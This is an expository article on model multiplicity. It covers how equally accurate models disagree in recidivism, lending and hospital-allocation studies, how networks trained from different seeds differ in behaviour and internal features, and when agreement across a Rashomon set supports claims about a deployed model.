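$$\text{capacity} = 2^{C}, \qquad C = \max_{w}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{f} w_f\, D\big(f(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Each model $f$ has a weight $w_f$, and the weights sum to 1. For any choice of weights, the centre $q$ is the probability with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' predictions. $C$ is the largest value this average distance can take as the weights vary. For person 10, the largest value comes from putting half the weight on a model that predicts 0.1 and half on E, which predicts 0.9. The centre is then 0.5, and each prediction is about 0.53 bits from it, so the capacity is $2^{0.53} \approx 1.44$.

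The capacity is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, its maximum is 2, which requires one model to be certain of "yes" and another to be certain of "no". Like ambiguity, the capacity can't fall when the set grows. Hsu and Calmon prove that determining it never takes more models than there are categories. For a yes-or-no outcome, the models at the two ends of the viable prediction range are enough, so the bank could show person 10 the full extent of the disagreement with just A and E.

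Many studies also report pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a randomly chosen case. For the five models it is 80%, although they are unanimous on only half the cases. The difference can be much greater in a large set. If, on each case, one of 100 models disagrees with the other 99, no case is unanimous, but pairwise agreement is still 98%.

### From recidivism to hospital places

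Marx and colleagues made the first exact measurements, using linear classifiers, without listing the Rashomon set or sampling from it. For each person, they looked for the most accurate classifier that would give that person the opposite prediction, and then checked whether that classifier's error was within the tolerance. El-Yaniv and Wiener had used the same kind of search, but Marx and colleagues ran it with a solver that can prove it has found the best classifier.

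On the COMPAS reoffending data, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the discrepancy was over 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. The good linear classifiers therefore agreed about only 56% of the people. A court that used a prediction only when all of them agreed would have to decide the other 44% of cases another way.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found more agreement. They studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where officials have used the RisCanvi risk assessment system since 2009. Their models are scoring systems that add up points for 43 features, such as a history of violence. A solver searched for accurate scoring systems with similar error rates across groups of people, and Singh and Castillo pooled 78 of the systems it found with a tolerance of at most 0.01.

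All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of 1,881 people released in 2019, and pairs of models agreed 91% of the time on average. Singh and Castillo also prove a lower limit on pairwise agreement. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a case, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about it, so agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over the cases. For a large pool of models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the models the search started from, the limit is about 54%. The observed agreement is well above that, so the models mostly made the same errors.

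The models agreed in their predictions even though the points they gave to many features varied widely. Equally accurate models can therefore be much more alike in their predictions than in how they work.

Marx and colleagues searched for a dissenting model for every person, while Singh and Castillo checked only the 78 models they had, so the ambiguity of the full set is at least the 30% they found and could be much higher. Singh and Castillo's models also had to satisfy extra conditions, including that no risk factor could lower a score, which may have removed some dissenting models. The two studies therefore don't show that reoffending is easier to predict consistently in Catalonia.

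How much the method of sampling matters is clear from Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They simulated a hospital that has to choose patients for a care programme. In one version, 32% of the patients would qualify by having at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, but there were places for only 25%. The hospital gave the places to the patients with the highest predicted probability of qualifying. Jain and colleagues collected models in four ways, keeping those with a validation loss within 0.01 of the best model found in the same way. These are averages over 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each:

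| What varied | Models | Pairwise agreement | Qualified patients selected by no model | by some models | by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features used by a scoring system | 1,674 | 95% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Sample used to train a neural network | 997 | 97% | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Order of the network's training data | 959 | 99% | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Network's weights, adjusted after training | 999 | 99% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

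Pairwise agreement was at least 95% in every row, but the share of qualified patients whose place depended on the model ranged from 5% to 80%. The scoring systems are a different class of model, which explains part of this range. Among the neural networks alone, the share still ranged from 5% to 41%, although each sample had nearly 1,000 members.

Jain and colleagues also compared these selections with every possible selection that includes as many qualified patients. With 100 candidates, 50 of them qualified, there are about $2\times10^{19}$ ways to choose 25 people of whom 21 qualify. For the hospital in the table, two such selections agree about a patient only 80% of the time. The good models therefore produce a narrow range of the selections that would have worked equally well. But most of those selections can be identified only after it is known who fell ill, so the comparison doesn't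 show that the hospital overlooked anything it could have found with the data it had.

In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. AutoML packages train many kinds of model and recommend the best. The study used tolerances from 1% to 25% of the best score. Its Rashomon sets contain only models that each package trained and kept, so they are also partial samples.

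A larger share of AutoGluon's models were near-best, but H2O's near-best models disagreed more. Ambiguity and discrepancy were higher for H2O at every tolerance, its viable prediction ranges were wider, and its Rashomon capacity was slightly higher. The researchers limited H2O to 20 models because of memory problems, which they note complicates the comparison of set sizes. The limit is unlikely to explain the extra disagreement, because removing models from a set can't raise its ambiguity.

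Some of the conflict may arise because the study's main comparisons select models by ROC AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks the cases. Two models that rank the cases identically can still give them very different probabilities, and so may conflict.

Woźnica and colleagues also found that H2O's good models agreed less about which features mattered most. A bank using H2O would have more freedom to pick a model that produced the bank's preferred explanation for a refusal, without losing accuracy.

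### Hard cases and arbitrary choices

Good models may disagree about a person because the outcome is hard to predict, or because the modeller made a choice that had equally good alternatives. All five models put person 6's chance of default close to 50%, and their predictions differ because these estimates fall on different sides of the cut-off. For person 10, four models give a low probability and E gives 0.9, so the bank's choice of model determines whether person 10 looks like a safe borrower or a very risky one.

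In Singh and Castillo's study, most of the disputed cases seem to resemble person 6. For each inmate, they averaged the distances between the models' scores and the cut-off. A split like the one over person 10 would give a large average, because each score is far from the cut-off on one side or the other. The models disagreed mainly about inmates with small averages.

Jain and colleagues' results, however, suggest that which patients count as disputed partly reflects the modeller's choices. The number of patients whose place was in dispute depended heavily on what the researchers varied, even though the patients were equally hard to predict whichever way the researchers sampled the models. Patients whose place is disputed may still be near the cut-off.

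More data should help more in cases where models confidently disagree than in cases that are close to a coin toss. If models disagree widely about a large group of people, we can tell from the outcomes in that group which model is closer to the truth. Jain and colleagues describe methods that use this to reconcile two models, correcting them where they disagree until the combined model predicts better. A wide disagreement can remain after this only if it concerns few people or there are too few outcomes to settle it. Person 10, for example, may be one of very few borrowers with such a record.

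Agreement doesn't mean that a case is easy, either. The models gave person 5 the same range of probabilities as person 2, but person 5 defaulted. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested how many errors a program can catch by referring doubtful cases to a human expert. They gave each case a consistency score:

$$\Big|\text{average prediction} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big| \;-\; \text{average change in a model's prediction when the input changes slightly}$$

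If three models give probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and small changes to the input move their predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The program refers the case to the expert if the score is below a threshold.

Banerjee and colleagues included a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They trained the language model BERT for it many times with different seeds and kept 100 versions with error rates within 0.03 of the best. These versions are a sample, and all started from the same pretrained network, so they may understate the disagreement. The researchers set the threshold for sending cases to the expert so that the share sent would exceed the error rate of the 100 models' average prediction by at most 15 percentage points.

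With a single model, the program failed to refer about 40% of the model's errors. With three models averaged, it missed about 25%, and with all 100 it missed about 15%. Most of the improvement came within the first ten models. But even the full sample was consistently wrong about some cases, and checking for disagreement can't catch those.

The score also does not distinguish between two kinds of doubt. An average prediction of 0.5 may come from models that all give 0.5, or from a set in which half give 0.1 and half give 0.9. Referring the case to an expert may be sensible either way, but determining whether the doubt comes from the choice of model requires the range of predictions as well as the average.

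### The person whose outcome depends on the model

Hsu and Calmon worry that a person may be denied a loan or a university place because of something as irrelevant as the random starting weights of a network. The harm grows when a few companies or a government make most of the decisions, because the person is then subject to the same model everywhere. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They suggest that in some cases an institution should ignore the prediction or not use a model at all.

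Jain and colleagues argue that a good model isn't arbitrary merely because others are equally good. They use a definition by the philosophers Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the paper, and Deborah Hellman, under which a model is arbitrary if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. A model in the Rashomon set serves those purposes as well as any other. If the bank applies it consistently, it also treats two people with the same record the same way, which it wouldn't do if it drew a new model for each applicant.

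This reply shows that the bank has a reason to use model E, but not that it has a reason to prefer E to A. Person 10 can accept that E is a good model and that the bank applies it to everyone, and still point out that the bank's purposes don't favour the model that led to the refusal. Person 6 has a weaker complaint, because any cut-off will fall close to somebody, as with the pass mark in an exam, and all the models describe person 6 in nearly the same way.

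Jain and colleagues agree that relying on a single model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use at scale. If ten banks all use E, person 10 can't get a loan from any of them. If each bank instead picks one of the five models at random, person 10 can expect two refusals, and the chance that all ten banks refuse is about one in ten million. Creel and Hellman recommend this kind of random choice.

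Singh and Castillo's policy assigns each inmate the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, so it predicts that someone will reoffend only if all the models do. They defend it with the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in favour of the accused, and argue that it automatically gives inmates what a successful appeal would have. The models remain simple enough for staff to explain each score.

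On the test data, this policy wrongly predicted reoffending for 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the models the search started from. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%. Average accuracy across the two groups was almost unchanged, at about 70%. The policy therefore mainly shifts the burden of errors from inmates to the public, which a legal system may have good reasons to want. A bank that applied it to the ten borrowers would refuse only persons 3 and 4. It would not wrongly refuse anyone, but it would lend to three people who default, whereas each of the five models alone would lend to one or two.

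A hospital with a fixed number of places can't give every patient the benefit of the doubt, so Jain and colleagues favour a partial lottery there. They assume that people have claims to a scarce good, based on medical need for example, and that equally strong claims deserve equal chances. In their simulations, the hospital gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and raffled the rest among those who came next, with better odds for higher predictions. For the hospital in the table, 87% of the patients selected this way qualified, which is only about 1 percentage point less than without the lottery.

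Choosing a model at random can help only people on whom the good models disagree. Depending on the sample, between 10% and 29% of the qualified patients in the table would not get a place under any of the models. Some of these rejections may reflect a shared bias, since all the equally good models gave Black patients systematically lower predictions than equally sick White patients. For people whose claims the models don't account for, Jain and colleagues recommend collecting better information and being prepared to compensate those who still don't get a place.

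## What neural networks trained from different seeds have in common

Networks trained from different seeds often have nearly equal test scores, but they may still differ in their predictions on familiar kinds of data, their behaviour on unfamiliar data, and their internal workings. Agreement at one of these levels doesn't guarantee agreement at another. Nobody can list all the good networks, so the evidence comes from samples, usually of three to 100 training runs.

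### One hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started 100 training runs from the same copy of BERT, which had already learned from general text. Each run trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the last layer.

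On 9,815 new pairs of sentences from the same source as the training data, every model's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same verdict on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models were right about 6,526 pairs and wrong about 526, some of which are arguably mislabeled. The strict consensus therefore covers between 66% and 72% of the pairs, depending on how often all the models chose the same wrong verdict.

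McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one. In each of these examples, the conclusion does not follow:

| What the model has to notice | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object have swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
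| A phrase describes the subject | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A clause describes a noun | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw, so the banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns are joined by "and" | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge, so the athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The verb is passive | The student was stopped by the doctor, so the student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

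Models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar sentences differed by up to 72 percentage points on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score 50%. They agreed about passive verbs, but only because all of them were wrong nearly every time.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that split the 100 models into those that used grammar with some success and those that mostly ignored word order. The two groups lie in separate valleys of the loss, so the models' differences are more than random scatter around one solution. All 100 models started from the same copy of BERT, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating BERT's original training as well would have produced even more variety.

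### Questions the training data leave open

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, reported the same pattern in several other applications. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on new ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of these photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the original photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

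Pairs of networks disagreed about 16% of the clean photographs and 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The networks also made three times as many errors on ObjectNet, and two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong answers. The ratio of disagreement to error rate hardly changed, from 0.66 on the clean photographs to 0.69 on ObjectNet. The spread of accuracies on pixelated photographs is better evidence that the networks really differ.

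D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among ten networks they trained to detect eye disease in diabetics, varying only the starting weights for the last stage of training. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in the training data, but not for images from a fifth type.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures that vary with the seed from failures that arise because the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, so a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs can improve its score by looking for ink. Every accurate network might learn this rule and then fail in the same way on patients without ink marks. If the failure varies with the seed, the training data did not determine which rule a network would learn, and some equally accurate network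 may avoid the failure.

### Language models trained more than once

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 more language models from scratch, extending an existing family called Pythia to ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the ten at the largest size, whose loss had spiked during training.

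The models agreed only moderately on individual answers. On science questions, Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four possible answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa was higher early in training, about 0.7, when the models were much less accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong answers by default.

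*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the runs at each size to measure how much the models' next-word probabilities differed. The models became more alike while learning how common each word is, less alike when they began to use context, and then slowly more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so models can all become more accurate while their predictions grow further apart.

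Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare words ended further apart than at the start, when every model gave all words roughly equal probabilities.

The trend with size is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and results for somewhat larger ones are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, and still varied when only the starting weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three runs at 3 billion weights. But three runs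 are few, and an average over many tasks can hide differences that cancel out.

Seeds can also change the apparent effect of a training method. Both *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* and *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) study whether it helps to train a model on an artificial language, such as strings of nested brackets, before real text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, the best method raised the average score of a model with 3 billion weights by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three runs. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* covers several natural languages and smaller models, and some of its set-ups helped in one run and hurt in another, so a single run could have shown either result.

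Part of the variation in scores between runs comes from which cases happen to be in the test, not from differences between the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs training each of two sizes of BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller size, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar cases. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences in accuracy between runs therefore explain about 7% of the variance in the smaller model's scores and 86% of the variance in the larger model's.

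### One sum, several algorithms

Networks that always give the same answers may still compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks they compared got every test case right, so the strict consensus of their answers was complete, but the researchers found several algorithms inside the networks.

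Two of these algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm then adds the angles of the two numbers, so that 10 and 3 give 1 on a clock face. Adding the angles involves multiplication, which a network can do with attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different words.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1, such as 12 and 1, 11 and 2, or 6 and 7, lie on one line through the centre of the clock. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.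 When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy was 33%, and with three circles it was 91%.

The seed was only one reason the algorithms differed. Networks with strong attention tended to use the Clock algorithm, and those with weak attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock occurred at a higher attention strength. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, so a consensus across all the designs would not include even the circles.

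Universality is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is something a network represents, such as whether a word is French, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform a computation. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence for universality from the Pythia family, where models of all sizes develop certain circuits at about the same stage of training. One of these circuits contains induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

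A circuit's location may vary between models even if its function doesn't. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how the smallest Pythia models identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. Models trained from different seeds learned to do this in much the same way, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. (An attention head is a unit that determines which earlier words the model draws on.) All the models may therefore have a head that helps with ambiguous words, but not the same one.

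### Comparing networks whose parts do not correspond

Reordering a network's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so the third neuron in one network has no special relationship to the third neuron in another. To compare the insides of two networks, researchers need either a measure that doesn't depend on neuron order or a rule for matching parts.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times. They measured how much weight each attention head gives to each word of a prompt. These weights can be compared directly because every network is given the same words. For each head in one network, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other network, then averaged these similarities. In a design with eight layers, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the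 fifth.

These figures depend on how the heads are compared and how the models are trained. Allowing matches from any layer raised the similarities slightly, because a larger pool usually contains a closer match. Using longer prompts lowered them. Training with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that shrinks weights differently, made the heads in deeper models considerably more alike, while the models predicted text about as well as before. The data and the loss therefore don't fully determine how similar good networks are inside.

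Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied less than the attention heads. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares networks without matching their units. CKA builds a table for each network of how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, then compares the tables. They scored the attention heads on a different scale, so the size of the gap between the two results means little.

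CKA can also miss a lot of detail. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses it to compare the layers within each model, and finds almost the same pattern of similarity across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. Two models could share this pattern without having any individual feature in common.

A more detailed comparison uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. As *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, the features in two models' lists have no built-in correspondence. Suppose that one list contains A and B, the other contains X and Y, and these are the cosines:

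| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If a feature counts as shared when its best match has a cosine of at least 0.7, both A and B are shared because both match X, and the overlap is 100%. If each feature can have only one partner, the pairing with the highest total cosine is A with X and B with Y, and the overlap is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the overlap to zero.

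Even well-matched features may not work the same way in both networks. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared Pythia models with 70 million weights, trained from nine seeds. About 98% of the features matched one in another model's list with a cosine above 0.5. But an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activity worse than a constant guess would have. After McCann rotated the second model's activity to line up with the first's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it had on the model it was trained on.

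The 98% is hard to reconcile with the rotation, which was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. These models' activity has 512 dimensions, and in that many, even the closest of several thousand random directions to a given direction usually has a cosine of only about 0.2 with it. The matches before rotation may therefore come from how the autoencoders were made, possibly from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that a public collection of autoencoders all started from the same seed, which probably explains some good matches that other researchers had reported.

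The successful reconstruction after rotation is stronger evidence that the models share a structure, but it depends mainly on the directions with the most activity, so rare features could still differ. McCann also aligned two small transformers and tried to predict the effects of switching off parts of one from the corresponding parts of the other. The correlation of predicted with actual effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 that McCann had set as the standard.

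### Several explanations of one network

When autoencoders find different features in two networks, the cause may be a difference between the networks or between the autoencoders. To isolate the effect of the autoencoder, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of one Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. Each produced about 33,000 features.

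Features were paired one to one, and a pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions that reconstruct them. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two lists of 131,000 features shared 30%. Choosing the best match for each feature instead of pairing them one to one made little difference.

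Adding more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one list still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, so they weren't just noise. The overlap was larger for shorter lists, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

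*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that may be more stable. It divides a network's weights, instead of its activity, into parts. Two runs of the method on the same small language model, with different seeds, produced parts that agreed strongly, although this test covered only two prompts.

Circuits have the same problem as features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit by removing everything outside it and running what was left. They found 85 circuits whose answers were always right.

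Next, they looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation. For example, a network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of about 45,500. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways.

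As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but no network in these experiments had just one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one unimportant connection, much as minor variants inflate the number of good trees. The test for circuits is also lenient, since a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may contribute little when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the parts outside the circuit make no difference. They acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who believes so should show why it would disappear.

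There are signs that two circuits in a language model can work on the same tasks while differing in many of their connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, with both circuits in a pair taken from the same model. In some pairs, each circuit also worked on the other's variant, yet the connections found in both circuits typically made up only 54% of those found in either.

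A consensus of explanations differs from a consensus of models. When two models in a Rashomon set disagree about a case, the available data don't determine which is right. Méloux and colleagues' explanations all describe a single network, and each passed a test of how well it fits that network. The network's weights are fixed, so its answer to any input is fixed too. Two different explanations may also both be correct, because a network can contain two circuits that each perform the task. If the explanations conflict, researchers can experiment on the network, for example by switching off a part that is essential in only one of them.

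Consensus among autoencoders does not establish consensus among networks, or vice versa. Every autoencoder trained on one network might find a feature that networks from other seeds lack, and some autoencoders might miss a feature that all the good networks have.

Comparing explanations of different networks therefore requires knowing how well explanations of the same network agree. If two autoencoders trained on one network share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between two networks is hardly evidence that the networks differ. McCann's reconstruction test has such a baseline, since it measures how well each autoencoder reconstructs its own network's activity. The 98% match between features has no such baseline, and it is more than twice the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found within a single network. Two networks can't be more alike than one network is to itself, so the gap must come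 from differences in the models, the autoencoders or the rules for counting a match.

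## When agreement supports a claim about one trained system

People sometimes need to know how a model treated them when they can't inspect it. Rudin and colleagues note that companies often want to keep their models from competitors, even when they owe people an explanation. A Rashomon set can help here. If every member of the set has a property $P$, and the deployed model $g$ is a member, then $g$ has it too:

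$$\big(P(f)\ \text{for every}\ f\in R(\varepsilon)\big)\ \text{and}\ g\in R(\varepsilon)\ \;\Rightarrow\;\ P(g)$$

This rule is valid for any set and any property, so a wrong conclusion must come from a false premise. Five things need checking:

1. The system belongs to the model class.
2. Its loss is within the tolerance on the data that defined the set.
3. $P$ has the same definition, and concerns the same inputs, for the set and for the system.
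4. The search covered the whole set, or there is a known limit on what it missed.
5. Nobody has retrained or altered the system since.

Anyone who can inspect the system fully should test $P$ on it directly and doesn't need the other models. The rule is for people who know only what kind of model it is and how well it predicts, and for developers who haven't yet decided which member of the set to deploy.

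### A lender's case

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. An auditor uses them to list every decision tree up to four questions deep whose error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best tree's. The best tree errs on 20% of the loans, so the list includes every tree that errs on at most 21%. The lender has refused an applicant with a fairly high income. In every listed tree, income has a positive attribution for this applicant, meaning it raises the estimated chance of repayment. Postcode raises the estimate in some trees and lowers it in others.

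If the lender uses a tree of this kind that errs on 20.6% of the same loans, it must be on the list, and income counted in the applicant's favour. The auditor can say so without knowing which tree it is. For other systems, the claim may not follow:

| Deployed system | Does the income claim follow? |
|---|---|
| A listed tree | Yes |
| The average of several listed trees' estimates | Yes, even if the average is outside the class, because its SHAP attributions are the averages of theirs |
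| A majority vote of several listed trees | No, because a vote doesn't average the attributions |
| A similar tree that errs on 21.5% of the loans | Only if the claim also holds at a tolerance of 1.5 points |
| A neural network that errs on 20.1% | No, because the network is outside the class |
| A listed tree plus a rule that overrides it for some people | Not without a separate check, because the rule is part of the system |

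The network may well treat income as the trees do, but the list of trees doesn't show that.

When a claim is about one system, the Rashomon set only has to be large enough to include that system. If an auditor knows that the deployed tree has an error rate of 21.5%, which is 1.5 points worse than the best tree, they can set the tolerance to 1.5 points instead of using a conventional value.

The trained tree's loss has to be measured, because an ordinary training program may not produce a near-best tree. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a greedy method from 1984, rarely produces one.

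The claim can still hold after retraining, because whether a tree is on the list depends on its error on the 10,000 loans, not on how the lender trained it. If the lender refits the tree with this year's loans added, and the new tree still misclassifies at most 21% of the original 10,000, it is on the list too. The claim has no support for the new tree until someone measures that error.

Postcode is missing from the consensus because the good trees disagree about it, so the auditor can't conclude anything about how the deployed tree uses it. That tree might ignore postcode or depend on it heavily. In an extreme example from Edelhertz and colleagues, the set has just two models, each relying on a different one of two interchangeable inputs. Neither input appears in the consensus, yet the deployed model relies entirely on one of them. To find out how the deployed model treats postcode, someone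 has to examine that model, for instance by changing only the applicant's postcode to see whether the estimate changes.

### What it means for a model to use postcode

Even that test answers only one version of the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating SHAP attributions when features are correlated. SHAP adds features one at a time, and the two methods differ in how they fill in values for those not yet added. The interventional method fills them in without regard to the features already added, so a feature the model never uses gets no credit. The observational method fills in values that usually accompany those already added, so an unused feature can get credit for the information it carries about the others.

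The two methods can disagree even about the sign of an attribution. Suppose a model's score is simply the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average. The average wealth of a postcode, measured the same way, has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and both are normally distributed. An applicant's income is 0.5 standard deviations above average, and the wealth of their postcode is 2 standard deviations above average.

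| Method | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Observational | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0.5 |

The observational figure for income, −0.3, is the average of two changes. If income comes first, learning it raises the expected score from 0 to 0.5. If postcode comes first, the expected score rises to 1.6 because people in that postcode usually earn a lot. Learning the applicant's income then lowers it by 1.1. If an auditor uses one method for the list of trees and the lender uses the other for the deployed tree, the auditor may find a contradiction where there is none.

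*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the methods as controversial. Chen and colleagues think it should depend on whether people want to know about the model or about the data. They recommend the interventional method for a refused applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. To test this, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked the features for each applicant by each method, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. Because those odds came from the model, the test shows which changes would affect its predictions, not which would make someone more likely to repay.

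The observational method is useful for a different concern, that a model may indirectly use a feature it was not given. In another test, Chen and colleagues used four features, including age and waist measurement, to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not one of them, but the observational method gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Similarly, a lender can remove postcode from its model and still favour some areas through inputs that are correlated with postcode.

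### Inferring how COMPAS works from models that imitate it

Laberge and colleagues give a real example in which the consensus was clear but the system was outside the model class. They fitted flexible regressions to the scores COMPAS gave defendants in Florida. They then compared two men ProPublica had written about: a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3.

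All the good regressions predicted a higher score for the younger man, and in all of them his age contributed most to the difference. His race raised his score in some and lowered it in others, so, as with the lender's trees, the consensus leaves out the sensitive claim.

Neither result establishes how COMPAS works. The regressions used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137, and their predictions were typically about two points off on a ten-point scale. Laberge and colleagues warn readers not to treat the analysis as fact about COMPAS. It does show that a model in which being Black does not raise the predicted score can predict COMPAS scores about as well as one in which it does.

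Fisher and colleagues assumed that some good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, without assuming that COMPAS itself is in the class. But when all the good models share a property, assuming that one of them matches COMPAS on that property is the same as assuming that COMPAS has it. The argument is therefore only as good as the independent reasons for expecting a match, such as a model that imitates COMPAS very accurately using the same inputs.

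### Four kinds of claim

People use Rashomon sets to support claims about the deployed system, the world, the training process and the available alternatives. Each kind needs different evidence:

| Subject of the claim | Lender's example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This system | The deployed tree counted income in the applicant's favour | Unanimity and membership, or direct inspection |
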